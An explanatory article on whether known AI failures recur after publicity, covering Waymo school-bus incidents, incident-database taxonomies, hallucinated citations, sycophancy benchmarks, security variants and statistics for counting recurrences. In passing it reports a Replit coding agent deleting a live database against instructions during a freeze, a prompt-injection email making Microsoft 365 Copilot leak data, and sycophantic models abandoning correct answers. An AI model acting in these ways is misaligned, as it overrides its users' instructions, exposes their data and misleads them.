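# Do known AI failures recur after they become public, and what does recurrence show about learning?

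## What is a recurring AI failure, and why would recurrence show whether anyone learned?

A recurring AI failure is one that happens again after an earlier case has become widely known. In the autumn of 2025, for example, news media reported that a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which handles vehicle defects, opened an investigation based on that one report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo finished installing a software fix on November 17. On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, as pupils were getting on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes that event in *Automated Driving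 System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The sequence of events does not establish that Waymo failed to learn, though that may be true. Similar pairs of events appear throughout the short public history of AI, from invented court citations to false accusations of welfare fraud, and commentators conclude from them that those responsible did not learn. We need some definitions to judge whether that conclusion is right.

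### The terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. This broad definition goes back to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events. Other definitions are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. Those of the European Union's AI Act and of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, mainly cover harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers some kinds of deception by a model that raise the risk of catastrophe before anyone is hurt. The choice of definition matters here because there was no crash in Austin, so a register limited to actual harm would probably not show a repeat.

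The first publicized incident is the widely reported case after which those responsible can be expected to know of the failure. Repeats are counted from its date, even if there were earlier cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account, in which the first known event was on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then moved on before the stop arm had folded back. The company found it through its own monitoring, and police issued no citation. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it judged that there had very likely been other incidents before the one in the news, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Mileage is one measure of exposure, which is how much people use a system and can also be counted in court filings or conversations. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure,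 so a fleet that doubles its mileage can have twice as many incidents at the same failure rate.

A failure type is a class of incidents grouped by a stated rule, such as the same cause, the same harm or the same kind of system. In the AI Incident Database, a "variant" is an event that shares causes, harms and system characteristics with an earlier one (*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). A recurrence is an incident of the same failure type that happens after the first publicized one. A remedy is any change meant to prevent a recurrence, such as a software fix, a rule, an extra check or the withdrawal of a product. The learner is the person, firm, profession, industry or government whose learning a recurrence would test.

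Many of the best-known recurring failures involve language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce more. A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact, like the nonexistent court decisions that lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block.

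An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, sending messages or running code, rather than only answering. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data even if the user never clicked on the malicious content.

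### From a repeat to a failure to learn

Research on organisations has a definition of learning from failure that is more demanding than everyday usage. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a review of the field, treat it as a process: people identify a failure, analyse its causes, then search for a solution and put it into practice. Outsiders can see very little of this. They can see the next failure, and so they reason backwards from it. Written out, the reasoning has three premises:

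1. The learner knew of the first case.
2. The learner could have prevented the next one.
3. The next one was of the same type.

If all three hold, the learner had the information and the means, faced the same problem again, and let it happen, which is a fair description of not having learned. If any one is false, the repeat is still a harm but no longer good evidence about learning.

A failure can recur because the people building a new product never heard about the earlier one. McGregor imagines a product manager who is designing a recommendation system for children and ought to find out that YouTube Kids once recommended inappropriate content. A manager who never came across that case may build the same fault into a new product, but it would be odd to say that the manager had ignored a lesson. Waymo, however, cannot say it was unaware of its failures. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka,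 2025), an email NHTSA sent the company on November 24, 2025, referred to a letter in which the Austin school district had listed 19 documented violations.

It is harder to settle whether a repeated failure could have been prevented. In another of McGregor's examples, an automatic translation turned a social media post that said "good morning" into "attack them", and the user was arrested. McGregor wrote in 2020 that no technology could then rule out such mistakes, so a second bad translation would not have shown that anyone was careless. But McGregor also recommended telling readers when a text is a machine translation, which any company could have done. A company that can't fix its model may still be able to limit the damage, so being unable to prevent the error should not excuse a failure to label the translation.

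A definition of recurrence also needs to account for repair time. Waymo's safety committee decided on its software fix on October 30, and the last car received it on November 17. The company knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Those that came after the first news report count as recurrences by date, but they mostly reflect how long a repair takes.

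The Austin case shows how hard it can be to decide whether two failures are the same. According to the recall report, an August 2025 software release changed how Waymo's cars predict the movements of other road users. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. On January 12, a car stopped and its software sent a human helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The danger was the same, but the cause was different according to the NTSB's preliminary account, so the November fix could have worked as intended without preventing this failure.

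That does not quite clear the company. Under the strict test in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), two incidents are the same failure if the same concrete measure would detect or prevent both. The software fix was not such a measure. But the school district's letter had also asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual pick-up and drop-off times, and the January incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. A pause during those hours would have prevented the violations with either cause. Whether Austin counts as a repeat of the same failure therefore depends on which remedy is considered, and someone who thinks the pause was a reasonable request will judge Waymo more harshly than someone who looks only at the code.

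Later figures have not resolved this. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and much more time has passed since, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly number had dropped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March, and notes that opening an inquiry is not a finding. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents, which is the most important fact for judging whether Waymo learned from the earlier ones.

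Dahlin and colleagues come close to the three premises when they sort the research on learning from failure into opportunity (information and time), motivation and ability. In *Learning from failure is harder than we think*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, Kristina Dahlin says the three multiply: "If one of them is zero, learning is zero." An observer cannot tell from a repeat alone which of them was zero. The premises about knowledge and preventability more or less rule out a lack of opportunity or ability, which leaves motivation. So when the premises hold, saying that someone has not learned accuses them of lacking the motivation to learn.

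Even then, a single repeat is weak evidence that no one learned, because a good remedy can prevent nine tenths of failures and still leave the rest. Dahlin and colleagues call a bad outcome that follows a correct process a "spurious failure". They also describe the reverse, a faulty process that happens to end well, which makes a period without reported failures ambiguous too. For example, when a self-driving car wrongly passes a school bus and no child is crossing, there is no injury to alert anyone to the error.

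Some developers already use recurrence to measure their own work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of the rules that govern AI coding agents in one system, lists failures and whether each came back. It counts a failure as not recurring only if at least seven days have passed since the fix, and marks it "Unknown" if less time has passed or the records don't show whether it recurred. Two AI models coded the incidents separately. The second judged recurrence for a sample of only 30 and disagreed with the first on eight of them. These unknowns and disagreements arose even though the project had a complete log of every change, which courts and city streets do not have.

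### Whose learning?

The claim that "nobody learned" doesn't specify who was supposed to learn. The three premises can be true of one learner but false of another, even for the same incident.

The clearest case is one person making the same mistake twice. A lawyer whom a judge has punished for citing an invented decision certainly knows about the first mistake, and any lawyer can check citations. Even so, repeating a mistake doesn't always show indifference. Neuroscience News' *Do We Really Learn From Failure?* describes research on more than 300 Californian heart surgeons, which found that some forces help people learn from their own failures while others hinder it, and that which prevail depends on conditions.

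A company can repeat a failure even if no individual in it does. Waymo's engineers wrote the faulty release and somebody in Michigan answered the question wrongly, so the two events belong to a single learner only if that learner is the company as a whole. Organisations often leave it to chance whether anyone connects such events. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a study at a national space research centre, most of the engineers attributed recurring failures to a lack of structure in how they learned from them. Responsibility for avoiding repeats had shifted to individuals, especially newcomers, and one engineer described the induction process for new staff as the safeguard.

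For a profession or an industry to learn, lessons have to pass between people who have never met. Suppose a hundred companies launch the same kind of product one after another, and each has the same failure once, then fixes it for good. The public record would show a hundred incidents, 99 of them recurrences, even though no company failed twice. Each company learned from its own mistake, but the industry failed to pass the lesson on. Similarly, if a lawyer first uses a chatbot in 2026 and files an invented citation, that filing is almost no evidence about the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who may have checked every reference since. It is better evidence about the new lawyer, and perhaps about the law schools, employers and bar associations that could have warned them.

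The inference is even weaker when the failure recurs in another country. A welfare ministry may know little of a scandal that happened abroad, in another language and under other laws. Dahlin credits regulators with much of the learning in industries, because they gather data across firms and see patterns that no single firm can. Governments that buy fraud-detection software have no such common regulator, so we can't assume without evidence that they know of one another's failures.

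### McGregor's argument for a collective memory

The AI field got the idea that repeated failures point to a lack of learning largely from McGregor's paper. The paper claims that AI systems cause harm "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies keep making the same mistakes. Before the database, a few individuals kept lists of AI failures in shared online documents, and developers had to page through them to find out what had gone wrong with similar products.

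McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on two existing systems. Commercial aviation investigates its accidents and near-accidents and files the results in a searchable database, a practice McGregor partly credits for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list numbers every publicly disclosed software security flaw (141,076 at the time) so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name. The AI Incident Database adopted this numbering, grouping all reports on one event under one incident number. It opened with more than 1,000 reports, mostly press articles, and was intended for product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. McGregor argued that once bad outcomes are listed and shared, a company can no longer go ahead without knowing about them.

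This argument concerns the first premise. In McGregor's account, companies repeat mistakes because they do not know about them, so recurrence is a sign that they lack a way to find out about earlier failures, and it is little evidence of whether they are willing to learn. If the database worked, later repeats would mean something different, because ignorance would be a poor excuse. The paper gives examples of failures that a search would have turned up, but it does not count how often companies repeat one another's mistakes or how often ignorance was the reason.

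Five years later, developers had learned less from the database than McGregor hoped. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed the 962 incidents then in the database and agreed with critics that it falls short of its original mission. Air crash investigators publish technical findings, but press reports seldom contain that much detail, so a developer may know that a failure happened without knowing how to prevent it. The database's editors had tried to fill this gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

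Kumar and colleagues have since extended McGregor's project to AI agents, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. They record mechanisms that general databases often leave out, such as how an attack entered the system and whether the agent itself took the harmful action. But for 390 of the 487 records, they found no information in the sources about how the safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, rule out using their counts as failure rates.

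## When do two AI incidents count as the same failure?

No two incidents are alike in every respect, so calling one a repeat of another requires deciding which similarities matter. Classifications of AI incidents are mostly based on four features: the technical cause, the harm, the system and its setting, and the missing safeguard.

Whether two incidents count as the same failure can depend on the rule used to compare them. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a Tesla whose Autopilot software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and another for a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel, allegedly while driving itself, and caused a pile-up. The two match if the rule is "the same maker's driving software", but not if the rule is about harm, because only one ended in a crash. They also match by missing safeguard if that safeguard was a driver ready to overrule the car. Causes are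 harder to compare. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors and collaborators, notes that reports on such accidents often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one from another.

Each grouping suits a different purpose. Engineers need to group incidents by cause to see whether a fix worked, while victims and lawmakers usually care about the harm, whatever caused it. Grouping by system and setting identifies who could learn from the incidents, such as one carmaker or one profession. Grouping by missing safeguard is the most relevant to learning, because someone could have supplied the safeguard. But public sources seldom describe how safeguards performed, as Kumar and colleagues found for AI agents.

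### Reports, incidents and variants

The AI Incident Database files all reports on an event under one incident number. By 2024 it had more than 3,000 reports on about 750 incidents. Counting reports instead of incidents would give about four times as many failures, and would mostly measure journalists' interest.

Editors also have to decide what counts as one event. McGregor's example is incident 3, which combined 18 reports on the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The second crash was a very clear recurrence, but it does not show up in a count of incident numbers. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, also has a single number. Paeth and colleagues see a case for treating the harm to each family as a separate incident. They add that it is unclear when the faulty algorithm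 came into use, which makes it hard to choose a date to count from.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposes the term "variant" for an incident that matches a known one in its causes, harms and AI systems. Grouping variants together would save editors work. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint repeatedly misidentifies people, editors cannot research every case, so they would number the first and list the others under it as 500.1, 500.2 and so on. Language models that make the same kind of mistake for thousands of users create the same problem. A separate list of "issues" covers systems that look dangerous but have no known victims yet.

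All three conditions must hold, so variants are a poor measure of whether an industry has learned. If a second lawyer files invented cases from the same chatbot the first lawyer used, the filing is a variant and gets no new incident number. It would be a new incident if the cases came from another company's chatbot. The number of incidents can therefore rise as a failure spreads to new products, but stay flat while one product repeats the same failure every day.

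Software can already do part of the editors' job. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* uses 3,805 reports on 815 incidents to train and test a program that matches each report to its incident. The program converts the title and text of every report and incident into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then ranks the incidents by how close their lists are to the report's. On 475 reports held back for testing, the right incident was among the first three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for an older method that matches keywords. With titles alone, the program's score fell to 77.2%. When the researchers added the training reports in order of date, in five steps, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.3%, with a dip to 88.3% on the way.

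These results are good, but the task was narrower than spotting repeats. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the program never had to recognise a new incident or decide whether it repeated an old one. Two crashes with the same cause may share none of the names, places and dates that link two articles about one crash. The researchers warn that comparing texts can miss causes the reports do not describe.

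### Classifying by harm and by cause

McGregor deliberately left classification to others. The companies and civil society groups in the organisation behind the database disagreed too much to adopt one scheme, so the database allows several. The two most prominent cover different aspects of an incident. The AI Harm Taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which observers usually cannot see directly. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers what a system was for, how it worked and which technical faults led to the harm.

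The second scheme looks better suited to a study of recurrence, but its labels are less certain. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), which introduced the scheme, reports that expert annotators recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes for each of the first 41 incidents. They marked just over half of all their labels as "potential", meaning likely rather than known. Two incidents might share only one cause out of four, and that cause might be marked only as potential. The scheme is also little help with deepfakes, where the software does what its user wants and the harm comes from the use.

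Later researchers have classified failures differently. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents by 41 kinds of harm and 14 "failure modes", which include misuse by people as well as technical faults. They took an older list's single category for implementation faults and derived three from it: hallucination, failures of common sense and failures to respect the norms of a situation. An incident that counts as a repeat under the old list may therefore be the first of its type under the new one.

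The databases do not record the same facts. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another large public collection. Neither had a field in its basic record for an incident's cause, its severity or the software version. Without the version, a reader cannot tell whether the second failure happened in a product that already had the fix.

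### How far coders agree

Researchers usually have two or more people, called coders, classify the same incidents separately, then measure how well they agree. Two common measures, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, equal 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as they would by chance.

Two coders who sorted incidents by area of use and ethical issue for *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) agreed closely overall, with an average alpha of 0.94. For AI in recruitment, however, alpha was only 0.43, because one coder filed automated dismissals under recruitment and the other filed them under the supervision of workers. The disagreement came from where each coder drew the boundary rather than from carelessness, so a count of "AI recruitment failures" would have depended on whose boundary was used.

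Causes seem harder to classify reliably than harms when the evidence comes from public reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports agreement on a sample of 150 that was acceptable for types of harm but only moderate for failure modes. It treats every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 breakdowns in services that run AI models into four root causes, and a check of agreement on 31 of them gave a kappa of 0.89. Four categories are easier to apply than a dozen, and engineers looking at production systems probably had better information than people reading newspapers. Causes can therefore be classified reliably, but press coverage may give too little detail to do so.

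Coders also disagree about recurrence itself. In a trial for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people attached descriptive tags to five AI security incidents. On average, the tags they had in common made up 71% of all the tags they used, which is reasonable. ChatGPT's overlap with them was only about 55%. One of the human coders' disagreements was over how far an incident generalises to other cases, and the researchers knew of no standard procedure for deciding that.

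Teams normally settle such labeling differences by discussion, as Li and colleagues did, so each incident gets one final label. Another team might discuss the same incident just as carefully and choose a different label.

### Three false citations

The effect of a wide or narrow definition is easiest to see with a few simple cases. Suppose that all three of the following happen after *Mata v. Avianca*, and that a language model made up the false part each time. A lawyer's brief cites a court decision that does not exist. Another brief cites a real decision but quotes words that its judges never wrote. A scientific paper lists a nonexistent article among its references. Whether they are recurrences depends on the rule:

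| Case | Narrow rule: a court filing cites a decision that does not exist | Middle rule: a court filing misrepresents the law because of AI | Broad rule: a hallucination gets into a professional document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented decision in a brief | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Real decision misquoted in a brief | Not a repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Invented reference in a scientific paper | Not a repeat | Not a repeat | Repeat |

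The same three events can count as one, two or three recurrences, depending on which failures count as the same. So any total of court cases with AI errors depends on whether it includes misquotations.

Each rule in the table is a little wider than the last, but there is more than one way to widen a definition. Another middle rule would be "a professional document cites a source that does not exist", which includes the scientific paper and excludes the misquoted decision. A judge would probably prefer the middle rule in the table, and a company that sells reference-checking software would prefer this one.

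Lawyers' own categories don't settle whether two incidents are the same failure. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on legal hallucination, lists eight ways a legal answer can fail. It groups invented quotations with invented cases, since neither exists, and has a separate category for genuine sources that don't support the claim. Its example of the latter is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks if the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A chatbot that says yes can cite a real rule with a 30-day limit, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A program that only checks whether a citation exists would pass this answer.

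Grouping by safeguard gives yet another result. The strict test treats two incidents as the same failure only if one concrete measure would stop both. Searching for the case name would expose the invented decision but miss the misquotation, so under this test they are different failures. Under a broader rule, where the measure is to open and read every source before relying on it, all three incidents count as the same failure because that would have stopped them all. The broad rule is quite fair, since the people involved should have been reading their sources anyway.

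Looking for repeated failures is pointless if the categories are too narrow or too broad. With enough detail, every incident is unique and nothing recurs. A very broad category will always have another example soon. Almost a fifth of the incidents classified for *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset drawn from news stories, come under "lack of capability or robustness", which could include both a mistranslation and a robotaxi crash.

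### One word, two rankings

Sycophancy is a harder case because researchers use one name for behaviours that may not belong together. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), SycEval, and the least sycophantic on another, ELEPHANT.

Different versions of Gemini may explain part of this, but the tests also measure different things. In SycEval, the tester disputes a model's answer to a factual question and sees whether the model gives in. ELEPHANT uses open-ended requests for advice, often about personal conflicts, and compares how readily models and people offer validation, avoid being direct and accept the user's version of events. A model can keep its answer to a factual question when challenged and still side too readily with users who describe a personal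 conflict.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours for how sycophantic they were. While 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they agreed much less on what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, on a scale where 1 would mean that any expert could stand in for any other. The average over all 106 was very stable, at 0.960, which suggests that the experts share a core idea of sycophancy. The behaviour they rated most sycophantic was dropping a correct answer when the user objects. But a benchmark usually comes from one small team, whose idea of sycophancy may be no more typical than one expert's.

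Whether a failure has recurred depends partly on how broadly it is defined, because a remedy for one behaviour may leave another untouched. Ye and colleagues cite experiments showing that agreement and praise are separable inside a model, so researchers can adjust one without the other. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it too flattering. If a later OpenAI model stops flattering people but gives way when they dispute a fact, it repeats the failure if the failure is defined as sycophancy, but not if it is defined as flattery. Failures can also be grouped by harm. A California bill, SB 1119, defines excessive sycophancy by its likely effect on a user's autonomy and decisions, without listing the behaviours that would produce it.

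### Flaws, weaknesses and variants in software security

Software security faces a similar problem and keeps separate lists for single flaws and for types of flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, one of McGregor's models, is for single flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the people who assign CVE numbers should consider whether two flaws are "independently fixable". For example, if a program writes past the end of its memory space only when a number has first grown too large to store, the two faults count as one flaw. Under a related rule, which the security company Semgrep quotes in *The CVE program’s new rules*, products that share the faulty code share a number, while products with separate code should normally get separate numbers even if the mistake looks the same. By that logic, a fault in one language model would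 count as one failure even if it appeared in ten chatbots built on that model, while similar faults in two models that rival companies trained separately would count as two.

Types of flaw go on another list, the Common Weakness Enumeration. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines four levels of weakness. The broadest are "pillars", such as incorrect calculation, followed by "classes", such as uncontrolled use of resources. "Bases" are specific enough to suggest a way of detecting or preventing the weakness, and "variants", the most detailed, are tied to a particular kind of product or programming language. AI researchers could also borrow the glossary's term "loose composite", and sycophancy looks like a good candidate for it. The term means something the public regards as one weakness but which is really a list of different ones.

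Google's security researchers use "variant" in another sense, which is the most useful one for judging whether anyone learned. They track zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, and call a new flaw a variant if it is closely related to one already reported or fixed. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero team, found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days disclosed by mid-June 2022 were variants of flaws that software makers had already patched. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days in all of 2022 were variants, or 41%, compared with 25% in 2020.

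Stone gives examples of incomplete fixes. For one Windows flaw, the makers blocked the route attackers had first used but left the underlying fault, so attackers found another route. For an Apple flaw, the fix rejected sizes that were too large but not sizes that were too small. A separate post by Stone (2022) traces a Safari flaw that developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016, and that attackers were exploiting by 2022. According to Stone, more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first six months of 2022. The makers knew of the earlier flaw, had the means to prevent the next one, and faced a closely related fault, so these cases nearly meet all three premises of the argument that recurrence shows a failure to learn. Stone adds that thorough patches take investment and planning, which can conflict with the need to protect users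 quickly.

Google's figures also depend on which earlier flaws qualify. The count of 17 includes variants of any flaw that was already public. Only eight, about a fifth of the year's total, were variants of flaws that attackers had been caught using in 2020 or 2021. Those eight are more embarrassing because the earlier flaws were already known to be dangerous.

AI researchers can copy this method only in part. Security researchers can compare an old patch with a new attack and see why the patch failed. AI researchers can do something similar with a robotaxi's software if the company or a regulator publishes the cause of the failure. A hallucination has no faulty line of code to compare, and outsiders usually have only a news story.

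### A rule for counting

Anyone who wants to use repeats as evidence should define the failure type, the learner and the start date before counting. If the learner is the US legal profession, the count might cover court filings by lawyers that cite a nonexistent decision, starting from the first national press coverage of *Mata v. Avianca*. The definition should also say how to treat borderline cases such as misquotations. If the learner is a chatbot company, the count covers fabrications by that company's product, starting when the first such case became public.

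The order matters because someone who chooses the type afterwards can get almost any result. A critic can widen it until the new incident matches the old one, and a company can narrow it until nothing matches. When the cause is unknown, as it often is, it is safer to define the type by harm or setting and make no claim about whether a particular fix worked. If two definitions both seem reasonable, a report can use both, as Google did when it published both the 17 and the eight.

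## How can recurrence be measured when use and reporting keep changing?

Even after a researcher has fixed the failure type, the learner and the start date, a count of recurrences can rise while a system gets safer. The count depends on three things:

recorded cases = exposure × failure rate × detection share

The detection share is the fraction of failures that somebody notices and records.

In an invented example, people use a chatbot a million times in one year, it fails once in every 10,000 uses, and 10% of the failures reach a database. That makes 100 failures and 10 recorded cases. The next year, people use it five million times, it fails once in every 20,000 uses, and 20% of the failures reach the database. That makes 250 failures and 50 recorded cases, so the recorded count rises fivefold even though the failure rate halves.

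The company's engineers halved the chatbot's failure rate, although anyone who looked only at the database would conclude that the company had learned nothing. The failure rate is a better measure of learning than the number of failures, but the number, which rose from 100 to 250, is the better measure of harm to the public.

A falling count is just as ambiguous. The number of recorded court cases with invented citations fell from quarter to quarter during 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, or courts may have stopped remarking on the problem.

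### Comparing two periods

The usual way to compare two periods is a rate ratio. Each period's rate is its count divided by its exposure, and the ratio is the later rate divided by the earlier one. Both years in the example have 10 recorded cases per million uses, so the ratio is 1.

Counts also vary by chance. If failures are rare and independent of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. That gives an approximate 95% interval for the ratio in three steps:

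1. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio. Here it is 0.
2. Work out the standard error, √(1/earlier count + 1/later count). Here it is √(1/10 + 1/50), or about 0.35.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors up and down from the logarithm, then convert back to ratios. Here the interval runs from 0.51 to 1.97.

The recorded rate could have almost halved or almost doubled. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten cases in the earlier year, so more data from the later year would barely reduce it.

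The true ratio of the failure rates is 0.5, just outside the interval, because the calculation allows for chance but not for the doubling of the detection share. If the researcher knew about the doubling, they could divide the estimate and its interval by two, which would give the correct ratio of 0.5 with an interval from 0.25 to 0.99. Researchers seldom know the detection share, so a narrow interval can be a precise estimate of the ratio of detected failure rates rather than the true ratio.

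The approximation is unreliable for very small counts and can't be used when the count is zero, which is the result a company hopes for after a fix. The Poisson distribution still works in these cases. Suppose the recorded rate was 10 failures per million uses before the fix, and none has been recorded in the 100,000 uses since. If the fix had no effect, we would expect one recorded failure on average, with a 37% chance of none. The chance of recording none would fall to 5% after about 300,000 uses.

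### Testing whether a remedy worked

Comparing totals from before and after a remedy cannot separate its effect from a trend that was already under way. If the recorded rate fell by 5% a month throughout both years, the average for the year after the remedy would be 46% lower than for the year before, even if the remedy did nothing.

Researchers can deal with this by using an interrupted time series. They split the record into months and fit an equation such as this one:

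log(expected cases) = log(exposure) + *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since the remedy

The term "after" is 0 before the remedy and 1 from then on. The number *a* sets the starting rate and *b* sets the existing trend, while *c* measures any sudden change at the remedy and *d* measures any change in the trend afterwards. A value of −0.69 for *c* would mean that the rate halved immediately. If the intervals for *c* and *d* both include zero, the data do not show that anything changed.

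The method needs many months of data before and after the remedy, and a remedy date that the researcher did not choose by looking at the results. Comparison with a similar product that did not get the remedy also helps, since a general change in news coverage should affect both products. Companies often act after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the remedy.

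In either kind of comparison, recording delays make failures look rarer in recent months than they were. Suppose 100 failures from each month eventually reach a database, half immediately and half over the next three months. The latest month will show only 50, and a remedy introduced that month will seem to have halved the problem. Researchers can leave out the latest months or divide each month's count by the share of cases normally recorded by that point. They should also group cases by when the failure happened rather than when it was reported, because a famous case often prompts people to report old ones.

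When cases cluster, the intervals are too narrow because they treat each case as independent. The 12 citations that Waymo connected with one software fault were hardly independent events. If the cases in the invented example came in batches of five, there would be only two batches in the earlier year and ten in the later one, and the interval for the ratio would run from 0.22 to 4.6. In a monthly series, the timing of a single batch can look like the effect of a remedy. A simple correction is to count batches instead of cases. Regression models that allow for extra variation are another option.

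Publicity is the hardest of these problems for a study of recurrence because it changes the share of failures that are detected just as counting starts. After the first case makes the news, victims recognise what happened to them, journalists look for more examples and judges begin to check. Recorded recurrences would rise even if the failure rate stayed the same. Later cases are less newsworthy, so a count based on press reports may then fall without any drop in failures. Counting only failures that nearly always leave a record, such as fatal crashes, partly solves this, but it leaves fewer cases and wider uncertainty intervals.

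### Which records have a denominator?

Hospitals can measure some kinds of harm per patient discharged. Most records of AI failures have no similar count of use, and even the crash reports that US rules require omit the miles driven.

| Source | How a failure gets recorded | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Press-based databases | A journalist covers it and someone submits the article | None |
| OECD monitor | Software picks it out of the news | None |
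| Court records | A judge or an opponent notices it | Cases filed, but not how many involved AI |
| Vulnerability records | A researcher or company reports a flaw | None |
| Repeated model tests | Testers run a set of prompts and score the answers | Number of prompts |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act reports | A developer reports it to the state | None |
| EU AI Act reports on high-risk systems | A provider reports it to the authorities | None so far |
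| Audits of documents | Researchers check every item in a collection | Number of items |

The AI Incident Database grew by 27% in about six months, from the 759 incidents Agarwal and Nene report for September 2024 to the 962 that Richards and colleagues could download the following March. The database cannot show whether people were using more AI, AI was failing more often or editors were busier. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors have submitted one, so the count depends partly on how much time those few people have. Better forms may not fix this soon, because even the 30-field standard record that Agarwal and Nene propose has no field for how much people use a system.

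The press also reports some kinds of failure more than others. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of their 499 incidents and hallucination in only 56. They warn that reporting probably favours sensational subjects such as deepfakes, and that people who use AI at work or university without permission have reason to hide it. They excluded the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor because its entries are compiled by software without manual review and its definition of an incident is broader. Software may apply a definition more consistently than volunteers do, but it still relies on news reports.

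Court and vulnerability records depend on how hard people look. A judge who starts checking citations will find more invented ones, and a company that offers rewards for security flaws will hear about more of them.

Testing each new model with the same prompts avoids the problems caused by changes in use and reporting, since the testers choose how many prompts to run and examine every answer. Any change in the results must then come from the model or from chance. But the prompts may not resemble what people ask in practice, and a developer can train a model to do well on a published test.

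### What the reporting laws add

Companies know about failures that never reach the press, so mandatory reports could be much more complete than press coverage. California's SB 53 has required such reports since January 2026. According to the bill analysis *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), developers of the most powerful models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include how much people use the model.

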